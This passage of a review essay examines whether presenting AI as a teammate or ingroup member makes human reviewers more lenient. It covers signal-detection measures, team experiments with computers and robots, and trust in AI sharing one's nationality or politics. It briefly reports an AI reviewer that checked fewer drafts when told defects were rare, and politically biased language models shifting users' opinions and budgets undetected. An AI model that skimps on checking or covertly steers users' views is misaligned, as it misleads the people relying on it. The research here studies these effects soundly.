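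A reviewer can miss errors because they can't tell good work from bad, or because they want more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. Then:

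sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, A's hit rate of 0.70 becomes 0.524, and A's false-alarm rate of 0.10 becomes −1.282. A's sensitivity is therefore 1.81 and A's criterion is 0.38. A reviewer with higher sensitivity is better at telling right work from wrong, and one with a higher criterion needs more evidence before flagging something.

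Now suppose two other reviewers used to perform like A, but have changed since their firm began calling its AI a teammate:

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct items flagged (of 80) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

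B and C have the same recall for different reasons. B has become lenient, and still tells good work from bad about as well as A but lets doubtful items pass. C has become inattentive, and catches fewer errors than A while raising as many false alarms. Counting correct decisions would hide B's leniency, because B gets 87 items right, compared with 86 for A and 82 for C.

Reviewer C's criterion (c) is also higher than A's, even though C flags correct items as often as A does. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between typical right and wrong items, and that midpoint moves when a reviewer finds them harder to tell apart. A rise in c is therefore clear evidence of leniency only if sensitivity hasn't changed, as is the case for B.

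Leniency can have more than one cause. A reviewer who wants to minimise harm should flag an item when the odds that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of missing an error, exceed the harm of a false alarm. A's behaviour makes sense for someone who knows that 20% of items are wrong and considers a missed error about twice as bad as a false alarm. B's behaviour would make sense with the same weighting if B believed that only about 9% of items were wrong. It would also make sense if B knew the true error rate but now felt that a missed error was slightly less bad than a false alarm, perhaps because the AI would take some of the blame. These two explanations correspond to p and s in the checking model, and signal detection can't separate them. To do so, the researcher has to ask reviewers what error rate they expect, or tell them the true one.

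Skipping work makes these measures even harder to interpret. A reviewer who worked exactly like A but signed off on two in seven items without reading them would, on average, catch 10 errors and wrongly flag 5.7 correct items. Sensitivity would be 1.47 and the criterion 0.73, so this reviewer would look like a mixture of B and C. Recording which files people open, and for how long, would show that the reviewer had skipped items.

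*Counting the Bandages* (2026) recorded checking in this way, but its reviewer was a language model rather than a person. The model caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These results show how a count of lookups can explain a change in errors caught. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also applies sensitivity and criterion to language models, to separate gullibility from excessive scepticism.

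Signal detection scores are reliable only when there are plenty of errors to catch. If A had caught one more error, A's sensitivity would have risen from 1.81 to 1.96. Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

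### Escalation and blame

The escalation rate, the share of work that reviewers pass to someone else, depends heavily on the incentives to escalate. When Wiles and colleagues offered an extra review for free, 98% of the comparison group asked for one, which left almost no room for a label to increase the rate. The rate fell to 45% in a version that paid managers for escalating if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them if they had caught most of them.

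The payments also made it possible to measure whether the right people were escalating:

escalation alignment = (poor reviews escalated + good reviews not escalated) ÷ all reviews

If 60 out of 100 managers review poorly and 36 of them escalate, while 30 of the 40 who review well don't, alignment is (36 + 30) ÷ 100, or 66%. That is only a little better than the 60% they would have scored if everyone had escalated. The cut-off is also rather coarse, since catching 49% of errors counts as poor and 51% as good. If a label makes people catch fewer errors, more of them ought to escalate, so a higher escalation rate isn't always a bad sign.

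Wiles and colleagues measured blame by asking managers to divide 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. The points given to the AI roughly measure the accountability wedge. But the total is fixed, so listing the AI encourages managers to take points from someone else.

Feeling responsible is also different from contributing to the decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes between the responsibility a mathematical model assigns to a person, the responsibility visible in their behaviour, and the responsibility they feel. A manager who takes 80 of the 100 points but signs the report without reading it would score high on felt responsibility and close to zero on responsibility visible in behaviour.

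### Measuring whether an AI is "one of us"

An experiment on ingroup AI also has to establish that people see the AI as part of their group. Identification scales ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I feel a bond with this group". A widely used one, which Colin Leach and colleagues published in 2008, has 14 items, including some on how central the group is to a person's self-image and how similar its members seem. Someone could score high on the scale while thinking only of the humans on the team, so the researcher has to ask about the AI separately.

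In the overlap-of-self scale that Arthur Aron and colleagues introduced in 1992, a person sees seven pairs of circles, from completely separate to almost completely overlapping, and picks the pair that best describes a relationship. The scale takes seconds to complete, but it measures closeness, and people can feel close to something they use all day without considering it a member of their group.

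Other measures rely on choices. Researchers can ask people to divide money between an AI and a person, adapting a task Tajfel gave schoolboys, or to choose their teammates. The trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments picked their AIs before each round, but they were trying to win, so their choices mostly reflected how good they thought the AIs were. A choice is better evidence of group feeling when the options are equally capable. Researchers can also measure how close people sit to a robot or let it come, though someone may keep their distance just to avoid a collision.

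Asking people about group membership before the task may suggest the idea to them, while asking afterwards lets the AI's mistakes affect their answers. Questionnaires may also miss the mindless social responses that Nass and Moon describe. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that research had neglected how teams form, including how they develop a shared identity.

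### What a valid test needs

Even with good measures, researchers need to test AIs of different reliability to tell misplaced trust from justified trust. Suppose a teammate label raises the share of output that people accept from 80% to 90%, whether the output is right or wrong. Out of 200 outputs, they accept 20 more. If the AI is right 95% of the time, those 20 include 19 correct outputs and 1 error. If it is right 60% of the time, they include 12 correct outputs and 8 errors. An experiment with only the first AI could make the label look harmless.

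Varying the AI's reliability also shows whether people adjust their trust to its performance. If they accept less of its output as it gets worse when it is labelled a tool, but still accept 90% when it is labelled a teammate, the teammate label has made their trust less sensitive to performance. If acceptance falls by the same amount under both labels, they are at least responding to what they see. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises to test whether people notice when AI output is wrong. It suggests randomising whether the AI or the human performs better, which would test over-reliance and under-reliance together.

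Researchers should also control how many errors people expect. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft when it was told that 3% of drafts were defective, although the true figure was 30%. Calling an AI a teammate might have a similar effect on people if it implies a low error rate. Telling everyone the same error rate would help rule this out, and any remaining effect would more likely come from something else, such as shared blame.

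A neutral arm, in which people learn only that an AI produced the work, shows which label is responsible for a difference. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice from a seemingly poor adviser, 37% towards advice from a neutrally described one, and 48% towards advice from a seemingly good one. The neutral figure shows that favourable descriptions accounted for 11 of the 16 percentage points between the highest and lowest figures. An experiment that compares only "teammate" with "tool" would have the same weakness as the stock market study, which had no neutral market.

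Adding a human employee as a comparison helps show whether an effect is specific to AI. If managers check an AI employee's draft less carefully than a tool's, the reason may be that they are supervising someone else's work, whether human or AI. The same draft from a human employee should then produce the same drop in checking. If it doesn't, the cause is more specific to AI. The human employee needs a history and rank similar to the AI's, so Wiles and colleagues gave the human "Alex" the same ones as ALEX-3.

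Finally, researchers need to check that participants both noticed the label and believed it. A participant may remember that ALEX-3 is an "employee" and still think the idea is silly. Dropping the sceptics afterwards can make the two groups less comparable, because if more people disbelieve "AI employee" than "AI tool", removing them leaves a more credulous group in the employee arm. Measuring credibility before assigning the labels is safer. Wiles and colleagues did this by asking managers, about a week before the main task, whether their organisation already listed AI agents on its charts.

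It also helps to choose the main measures in advance, because with so many possible ones, some will show an effect by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the public registration of the same trial, dates from the week the trial began and lists error detection, escalation and confidence in signing off among the outcomes.

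## Experiments that put computers and robots on a team

Team experiments give a person a reason to think of a machine as a partner, such as a shared name, score or university. Experimenters then check whether this changes how the person feels about the machine or responds to its suggestions. The earliest experiments used a text-only desktop computer, and most later ones used small robots.

### A shared name and a shared evaluation

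Social psychologists have two main accounts of what makes people a team. One is a shared identity, which can be as little as a common name. The other is interdependence, where each member's result depends on how the whole team does. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) varied the two separately.

Fifty-six students ranked twelve items by how useful they would be to someone stranded in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on every item with a computer and ranked them again. Some students were told they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and others that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". In each group, some were also told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, while the rest expected to be evaluated only on their own work.

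The computer's program ranked the items by shuffling the student's own ranking according to a fixed rule, without using any knowledge of deserts. An item the student had put second, for example, came out fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer's comments on the items were the same for everyone.

The table gives F values, which compare the difference between conditions with the ordinary variation among students. In an experiment of this size, an F above about 4 passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

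| Measure | Effect of a shared name | Effect of a shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of a team with the computer | 0.88 | 12.46 |
| Seeing oneself as cooperative | 0.02 | 27.90 |
| Rating the computer's information as good | 0.96 | 8.62 |
| Moving the final ranking towards the computer's | 0.23 | 10.80 |

The shared evaluation raised all of these, but the shared name had no effect. This is odd because a group name alone did have an effect on the schoolboys in Tajfel's minimal group experiments. Nass and colleagues suggest that a name might work only when it lets people assume they depend on each other, and half of their students had just been told they didn't. But the name added nothing for the other half either.

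Students who shared the computer's evaluation had more to lose from its bad ideas, which in the checking model is a reason to look harder. Instead, they had a higher opinion of the same comments and moved further towards the computer's ranking, which was only a scrambled version of their own. This looks like leniency, but it could also be sensible, since students might have inferred that the experimenters wanted a joint answer or wouldn't tie anyone's evaluation to a bad computer. The distance from the computer's ranking also doesn't show whether the students' answers got better or worse.

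*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) reported nearly the opposite result. Sixty students at the University of Queensland did the desert task and also rated a piece of writing. Some worked alone, some belonged to a team of people, and some to a team that included the computers. All saw a computer's suggestions and could then change their answers.

Across the whole sample, team membership made no difference. Johnson and Gardner then separately analyzed the 28 students who had a lot of experience with computers, because their earlier work had found stronger social responses in such people. When the computer was on the team, these students ended up further from its suggestions. On the desert task, their average distance was 32.7, compared with 20.8 for those working alone and 13.7 for those in a team of people only. The experienced students with the computer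 on their team also rated its information as worse.

Johnson and Gardner call this a black sheep effect, in which the experienced students accepted the computer as a team member and then judged it a poor one. That explanation fits awkwardly, because the computer behaved no worse on the team than off it. The students might instead have found a computer teammate ridiculous and answered contrarily. Johnson and Gardner reply that the less experienced students showed no such reaction, and that the experienced ones enjoyed the tasks more in either kind of team. With 28 people spread over three conditions, the study provides little evidence for either explanation.

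The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Johnson and Gardner used names and materials to form their teams, and describe no shared evaluation. So both experiments found that telling people a computer is on their team, without tying their results to it, doesn't make them more open to its advice. An "AI employee" that has a job title, but whose results aren't tied to the manager's, is closer to the blue computer than to the one that shared the student's evaluation.

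Another problem is that this evidence is old. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) suggests that people may no longer respond to an ordinary computer as they did in the 1990s, when it was a novelty. But robots are still a novelty for most people.

### Robots from one's own country or group

For *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt showed 78 German students identical pictures of a robot. They told half the students that it was called Armin, a typical German name, and that its developers were in Germany. They told the other half that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and that it came from a Turkish university. The students who were told about Armin rated the robot as warmer and better designed than the others rated Arman. They also credited it with more of a mind, felt closer to it and were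 more willing to live with it.

Jarrett (2012), in *Robot prejudice*, complains that the researchers didn't measure what the students thought of Turkish people, so we can't tell whether someone without a prejudice against them would still prefer Armin. The study also didn't include a robot of unstated origin. The preference for Armin could come from favouritism towards Germany, a penalty for Turkey, or a belief about which country builds better robots, and only the first is strictly ingroup favouritism. The ratings of mind matter most for oversight, because they could affect how much blame people shift to the machine. But the students only judged pictures and didn't have to approve any work.

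A minimal group, one made up for an experiment, avoids some of these difficulties because it has no history or reputation for engineering. Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2013), in *When a robot's group membership matters*, used colour to put people in the same group as a robot or a different one. People were more willing to interact with a robot from their own group and saw it as more humanlike.

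Unlike the previous two experiments, *The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour* (2017) asked people to accept or reject a robot's answers. The experimenters put people in either a "robot" group or a "computer" group, then had them play a cooperative visual tracking game with a Nao, a small humanoid robot that offered suggestions. They expected members of the "robot" group to sit closer to the Nao and take its suggestions more often. The group did affect how people approached the robot. It had no significant effect on whether they took its answers, although the difficulty of the task did. Two of the researchers, Christopher Stanton and Catherine Stevens, later worked on the shell game experiments described below.

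### Sparing a robot teammate

Team membership can change more than whether people accept advice. Its largest effects on behaviour towards robots come from a series of experiments, begun in 2017, in which Marlena Fraune and colleagues let people decide who would suffer an unpleasant noise.

*Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) reports an experiment with 81 students in New Mexico, who came to the laboratory four at a time. The experimenter randomly split each four into two pairs, added two robots to each pair, and gave every person and robot a red or blue armband. Some students had Naos as teammates, which greeted them in English. Others had iRobot Creates, which only beeped and had the same wheeled, disc-shaped body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

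The teams then competed to guess the prices of items such as a couch or a watch. The computer supposedly averaged the guesses of all four teammates, so each player's result depended on the others. After each round, one member of the winning team gave all eight players a blast of noise. That player chose from twelve volumes, 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five, and had to give each player a different one. Even a student who used the eight lowest volumes had to give someone 115 decibels. In reality, each student was playing alone against a program, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

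The students gave softer blasts to their own team than to the other team, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. Team membership had a much larger effect (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) than whether the target was human (0.18). Robot teammates got softer blasts than human opponents, whether the robots were beeping discs or Naos.

That result is less troubling than it sounds. The experimenter had told the students that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise comparably unpleasant. The students seem to have partly believed this. They rated a robot teammate's pain at 3.7 out of 7 and a human opponent's at 3.3, which was not a reliable difference, so they weren't knowingly hurting a person to protect a machine that felt nothing. The rule against equal volumes also exaggerated weak preferences by forcing the students to rank the players. Someone who cared only slightly about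 the team would still give its members the quieter volumes every time.

Reciprocity may not explain the favouritism, even though the program made teammates' blasts softer on average than opponents'. Fraune points to an earlier experiment in which people favoured their team to about the same degree before they had received any noise from other players.

Students gave robot teammates softer blasts than human opponents, even though they liked the two almost equally (5.6 out of 7 for both) and found them about equally useful. A questionnaire about attitudes would have missed this favouritism, but a question about belonging would have revealed it, because students felt more like a group with robot teammates (4.5) than with human opponents (3.7), though less than with human teammates (5.4). Students who felt more like a group with their robots, or found them more useful, tended to give them softer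 blasts, but these correlations were modest.

The finding has held up better than most in this area. The 2017 version used tiny robots with little more than a head and eyes, and later work found that the number of robots on a team of four (one, two or three) made no difference. *Ties That Bind* (Collins, Fraune and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in Japan. Japanese students also favoured their own team's humans and robots over the other team's, and they treated robots in general more kindly than American students had. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (2021) instead measured people's emotional reactions to wins and losses in a competitive reaction-time game. Across four experiments with 361 people, participants sympathised with players on their own arbitrarily assigned team and took pleasure in the other team's misfortune, whether the players were humans or robots.

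So people will favour a machine because it is on their team. The price game can't show whether they would also overlook its mistakes, because Fraune deliberately hid who had guessed what. The students had no record of good or bad guesses to weigh against team membership. Oversight depends on what people do when they have such a record, even an imperfect one.

### The shell game experiments

In *The black sheep effect* (2019), Andrew Steain, Stanton and Stevens reported two experiments that assigned robots to a group and gave them a record of answers.

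The participants, first-year psychology students at Western Sydney University, played a video version of the shell game. A white circle disappeared under one of three cups, and the cups slid around and overlapped for four seconds. The student said which cup hid the circle. A Nao robot then either agreed or said it disagreed and named another cup, and the student gave a final answer. The researchers measured trust by the switch fraction.

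Two Nao robots sat beside the screen. The experimenter said that they looked identical and had the same programmer but used different algorithms. "Psyc Bot" supposedly ran on one designed by cognitive psychologists at the students' own university, and "Eng Bot" on one designed by engineers at the University of Cape Town. Each robot had a banner with its university and discipline. In fact, a hidden experimenter operated both.

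The researchers also took several measures unrelated to the cups. After every ten trials, the student restarted the game by addressing one robot by name. At the end, the experimenter asked the student to wheel a chair over to the robots and sit anywhere comfortable, then measured the distance to each. Students also filled in questionnaires and picked one robot for a further task without knowing what the task was.

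In the first experiment, 18 students saw both robots answer on every trial. They preferred Psyc Bot in most ways that put them at no disadvantage. Fifteen of the 18 picked it for the mystery task, and it received 33 of the 45 valid requests to restart the game. They sat about 136 centimetres from Psyc Bot and 150 centimetres from Eng Bot, although that difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. But they were no more likely to accept Psyc Bot's answers than Eng Bot's (F = 0.17, p = .69).

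The design gave students few chances to favour one robot's answer over the other's, so the result is weak evidence that group feeling stops affecting choices once a score is at stake. On 16 of the 24 hard trials, the robots named two different cups, neither of them the student's, and nobody ever switched on trials like these. On another six, both robots named the same cup. Students switched 54% of the time on those six, but in doing so they followed both robots equally.

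Steain and colleagues call the 54% result a "majority rules" effect. The students seem to have counted each robot as a vote. They had some reason to, since two robots with unrelated algorithms are less likely to make the same mistake, but this reasoning fails when the votes aren't independent. Brandstetter and colleagues found no such pressure from unanimous robots in an earlier experiment where people judged the length of lines. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines the same problem with panels of AI advisers, where the pressure to conform has to be weighed against any gain in accuracy.

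### Poor robots and good ones

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 72 students and had each student deal with the robots one at a time. They also made the robots differ in accuracy, with one right on 90% of trials and the other on 70%. Some robots had a "warm" posture, leaning forward with open arms and a direct gaze, while others leaned back with crossed arms and looked away. Posture had no effect on any of the measured outcomes.

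Good oversight of these robots would mean accepting fewer corrections from the inaccurate one. If a student picks the right cup on 70% of trials without help, and the student's mistakes are independent of the robot's, an accurate robot will be right in about 76% of their disagreements, so the student should usually switch to its answer. With an inaccurate robot, the student and the robot will each be right in about 45% of their disagreements, and both wrong in the rest, so switching gains nothing. A student who is right on 80% of trials would do worse by switching to the inaccurate robot's answer, because the robot will be right in about a third of their disagreements and the student in nearly 60%.

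Steain and colleagues report that students took fewer answers from Eng Bot, the outgroup robot, when it was inaccurate than when it was accurate. They accepted answers from Psyc Bot, the ingroup robot, at about the same rate in both cases. The interaction between group and competence was significant, F(1,68) = 9.28, p = .003. In the questionnaires, however, students rated an inaccurate Psyc Bot below an inaccurate Eng Bot on intelligence, trustworthiness, warmth and the quality of its vision, according to the paper. They also sat further from the inaccurate Psyc Bot.

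Taken at face value, these results show the black sheep effect in the students' ratings but leniency in their behavior. The students rated the poorly performing robot from their own university most harshly, yet kept taking its answers when they played. A firm that surveyed its staff about an AI teammate would see the low scores and assume that people had become careful with it, when its error logs could show that they hadn't. Telling the staff that the system was poor would be unlikely to fix this, because they would already know, or at least would have said so.

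### Problems with the shell game result

The result deserves a good deal of doubt, for reasons that go beyond the usual complaint about students.

The students saw a total score halfway through and another at the end, but they never learned which cup had been right on any single turn. They could, however, see how often each robot disagreed with them. For the student in the example above, that would be about 7 times in 20 turns with the accurate robot and 9 times in 20 with the inaccurate one, a difference too small to show much about accuracy. Most of the inaccurate robot's mistakes also fell on hard trials, where the student was least able to recognise them. Steain and colleagues acknowledge that students may have reacted to a robot that argued a lot rather than to one that was often wrong. If so, the experiment measured reactions to dissent, which can be useful to a reviewer when it comes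 from a teammate.

People may also find it difficult to keep a separate tally for each of two identical robots. In *Perceptual discrimination in the face perception of robots is attenuated* (Abubshait, Weis and colleagues, 2023), 225 people learned which letter went with each of five faces, and they did worse with robot faces than with human faces of their own or another race. The Naos had banners, but a student who occasionally forgot which robot had said what would partly mix up the two robots' records.

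The pairing of the robots is a more serious problem. In all four combinations that Steain and colleagues used, one robot was accurate and the other wasn't. They report that when Psyc Bot was inaccurate, students sat 151 centimetres from it and 134 from Eng Bot, and they count this as a black sheep effect. But Eng Bot was accurate in that condition, so students who simply preferred the better robot would also have sat closer to Eng Bot.

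The pairing also clouds the main statistical test. Suppose students accept 40% of an accurate robot's corrections and 30% of an inaccurate robot's, and don't care in the least about universities:

| What the student meets | Accepted from Psyc Bot | Accepted from Eng Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate Psyc Bot, inaccurate Eng Bot | 40% | 30% |
| Inaccurate Psyc Bot, accurate Eng Bot | 30% | 40% |

Psyc Bot leads in one row and Eng Bot in the other. Labelling each row by Psyc Bot's accuracy will produce an interaction between group and competence, even though the students in this example have no group bias. The paper treats competence as something that differed between students, which suggests this kind of labelling. The F of 9.28 and the interactions in the questionnaires could then reflect only a preference for accurate robots.

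Steain and colleagues report that acceptance dropped significantly from an accurate robot to an inaccurate one for Eng Bot (p = .029) but not for Psyc Bot. This doesn't show that the drop was reliably larger for Eng Bot, which is the narrower claim that matters for oversight, because two drops of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. Testing that claim requires comparing the two drops directly.

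There are also signs that the group label didn't work as intended in the second experiment. Overall, students sat closer to Eng Bot than to Psyc Bot, the reverse of what the 18 students had done. The researchers didn't check whether the students felt any attachment to their university or to psychology. The label also carried other information, since an algorithm based on how human vision works might sound like the better tool for following cups, whoever designed it. The paper contains some reporting errors, such as a count of 18 men and 62 women in a sample of 72.

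A better version would be easy to run. Some students would meet two accurate robots and others two inaccurate ones, and a third robot would have no stated origin. Every trial would end by lifting the cup. Until then, the shell game illustrates well how people might criticise a bad teammate and still follow it, but it is only weak evidence that people behave this way.

### When trust comes first

All of these experiments assume that feeling that a machine is part of their group changes how people treat it. But people could also come to see a machine as one of them because they already trust it.

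Oberhofer (2025), in *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, studied 18 teams, each with three people and one social robot. Trust within the group appeared to spread to the robot. People who trusted the robot also saw its actions as better for the group, which in turn made them more likely to consider it a member. The sample is small for establishing a chain of causes, and the results would look much the same if some of the effects ran in the other direction, because people who feel that the robot belongs will also interpret its actions favorably.

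The order in which trust and the sense of a team develop matters in practice. If a title creates trust, a firm can avoid unearned trust by dropping the title. If trust creates the sense of a team, people will start calling a reliable system "one of us" whatever its title, and some of that trust will be deserved. In Oberhofer's account, trust creates this sense by changing how people see the robot's actions. This is dangerous because a reviewer who interprets a doubtful action charitably misses evidence that should have lowered their trust.

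That account also helps explain why assigning a machine to a team so often doesn't change whether people take its advice. A team name on a banner gives people no experience of working with the machine. In *More Isn't Always Better*, several participants said that an AI assistant that only gave advice didn't create any sense of reasoning together, and one said it "didn't seem to cooperate". The robots in the shell game also did little more than give advice.

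People can also exclude a machine from the team. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) put a voice assistant into conversations between human teammates and used their pronouns, "we" as against "they", to judge how united the team was. People treated an unhelpful AI with a robotic voice as an outsider and drew closer together, but they found an equally unhelpful AI with a human-sounding voice harder to exclude, and the team stayed less united. A natural voice might therefore make people less likely to reject a bad AI, although pronouns don't show whether anyone acted on its suggestions.

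*Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) found that people identified less with a work team when it included robot co-workers. This complicates the prediction that an AI teammate will benefit from people's loyalty to their team, because adding the AI may weaken that loyalty.

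## AI that shares one's nationality or politics

The team experiments used a colour or a banner to mark a robot as part of someone's group. Nations and political parties usually mean more to people than these markers, so any leniency towards an ingroup AI should be easiest to find when the AI shares a person's nationality or politics. However, this leniency may be hard to distinguish from agreement with the AI's views.

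Few people seem to object to favouring AI from their own country. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a UK survey in which fewer than a quarter of respondents disagreed that the government should prioritise British AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful foreign products. But respondents could have been thinking about jobs or national security, and might trust a British chatbot no more than an American one.

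### Trusting an ingroup AI with money

Sun, Xu and Xu (2024), in *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, measured trust with money in two preregistered experiments of 160 participants each, one in a laboratory in China and one online in the United States. Participants played a trust game with an AI that belonged to their ingroup or an outgroup and was either humanlike or not. Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep Bias*, describe this set-up as a low-stakes one consisting of a video introduction and a game interface.

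People trusted ingroup AIs more than outgroup ones, and humanlike AIs more than other AIs. The effect of group membership also depended on how human the AI seemed. Lau and colleagues summarise the result as greater trust in agents that are both ingroup and humanlike. If trust depends on the combination, a firm might raise it by presenting a talking avatar as a member of the customer's group, but gain little by doing the same with a spreadsheet program.

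These differences were all statistically significant, but that gives only a rough lower limit on their size. If a sample of 160 is split into two equal groups, the groups have to differ by about 0.3 standard deviations to reach significance, which is a fairly small effect. Sun and colleagues used a mixed design, which also compares the same people's responses under different conditions, and those comparisons can detect even smaller differences.

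Sending more money can be the best choice, depending on how much the AI returns. In the standard game, every dollar sent becomes three. If the AI returns half, a player gets back $1.50 for every dollar sent and earns most by sending everything, but if it returns a fifth, the player gets back 60 cents and should send nothing. An experimenter could test whether group membership makes people careless by varying how much the AI returns over several rounds and seeing whether players take longer to stop sending money to an ingroup AI that keeps most of it than to an outgroup AI that does the same.

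In the American experiment, an emotional connection with the AI helped explain the extra trust. That connection might not have much effect on how much people check the AI if *Personalized to Persuade* is correct that only trust in an AI's competence predicts whether people follow it.

In an experiment by Lau and colleagues, a lifelike avatar, Black or white and male or female, interviewed 215 people for a simulated job and then rejected all of them. Participants reported high trust after the interview whether or not the avatar matched them, but those whose race differed from the avatar's saw more ethnic bias and looked at its face more. Those who shared only race or only sex with the avatar thought the process less fair than those who shared both or neither, a result that a simple preference for similar AIs doesn't easily explain. The participants were applicants, not overseers, but complaints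 from applicants are one way a firm learns that its hiring system is biased. If applicants complain less about an avatar that looks like them, the firm may learn of the bias later.

### Political similarity

Wingen, Altenmüller and Dorrough summarise four studies with 1,752 participants in a conference abstract in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a meeting of social psychologists. In the first study, 499 Americans tended to trust language models more when they thought the models' politics were close to their own. But people may assume that a model they already like shares their views. In the second study, the researchers therefore varied which ideology 493 people believed a model had, and participants trusted the model more when its supposed ideology matched their own.

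The third study, with another 499 people, varied the similarity itself. Greater similarity raised trust and willingness to rely on the model's recommendations. The main results also held among 261 German students.

*When AI is (not) in your camp*, a preprint that seems to be a longer account of the same project, reports five preregistered studies with 3,293 participants. It adds a task with real donations, in which a chatbot's recommendation influenced people who didn't already know the charity. This exploratory finding doesn't establish that people followed a chatbot from their own side more readily, so the evidence for an effect of political similarity still consists mostly of what people say they trust and intend to do.

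Some of this trust is reasonable. A conservative who wants to know which think tank to support will probably get a more useful answer from an AI with conservative values. But the same person can't judge from the AI's politics whether it has added up the travel invoices correctly, and a rating of overall trust doesn't separate these two kinds of trust.

People may also mistake an AI's agreement with them for objectivity. In *Artificial Ideologies*, another conference abstract, 483 people talked to an AI assistant that either shared their views on politics, race or gender or presented itself as neutral. They considered the one that shared their views more objective, and this impression accounted for their greater willingness to let it make decisions. In the checking model, someone who mistakes agreement for objectivity would expect a lower error rate, p, and so would check less. *Right Advice,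 Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can similarly reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

Chen, Shan and Yang (2026) have registered an experiment, *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, that would measure political loyalty to an AI in money. Participants will act as employers and divide tasks between a human worker from their own party and a second worker, who may be human or AI and from either party. Over 22 rounds with each pair, the researchers will vary how much each worker earns for the employer. If an employer keeps giving tasks to the less profitable worker, the lost profit will show how strong the preference is. A parallel version replaces party with a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, a grouping Tajfel used.

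Because the employers know what each worker will earn them, they have less reason to guess at competence from party membership. That would remove one of the main ambiguities in the trust studies. But the study will measure hiring rather than oversight, and an employer might hire an AI out of loyalty and still check everything it produces.

### Persuasion by an AI from the other side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found that a politically biased AI influenced even people who disagreed with its politics, who might be expected to trust it less and so be harder to influence. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and had each person talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Participants weren't told which version they had, or that any version was biased.

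In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, one that liberals typically support, such as a 1900 wildlife law, and one that conservatives typically support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve. They then asked a liberal, conservative or neutral model about each topic and gave their opinion again. On the liberal topics, Democrats with the conservative model had about four times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats with the neutral model. On the conservative topics, Republicans with the liberal model had less than half the odds of a more conservative shift as Republicans with the neutral model. Models opposed to participants' politics reliably shifted opinions in three of the four combinations of party and topic type. The exception was Republicans using the liberal model on liberal topics, where the neutral model had already moved people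 in a liberal direction.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four departments. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The table shows how the departments' shares changed, in percentage points, for people whose model had opposing politics.

| Department | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
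|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the model's direction. Four, including both for education, differed reliably from the changes among people who talked to the neutral model.

Of the participants who used a biased model, 54% correctly said afterwards that it was biased, but their views seem to have shifted about as much as those of participants who hadn't noticed. Fisher and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. It is also unclear what participants who noticed the bias should have done, because there is no correct amount for a city to spend on veterans. A Democrat who ends up spending more has changed their mind, but hasn't failed to catch an error.

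These results are compatible with the trust studies because Fisher and colleagues never gave the model a political label. Participants had to work out its politics from what it said, even when it argued against their own side. Many were simply looking things up. In the opinion task, about 81% began by asking what the topic was.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, added the warning. They chose 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

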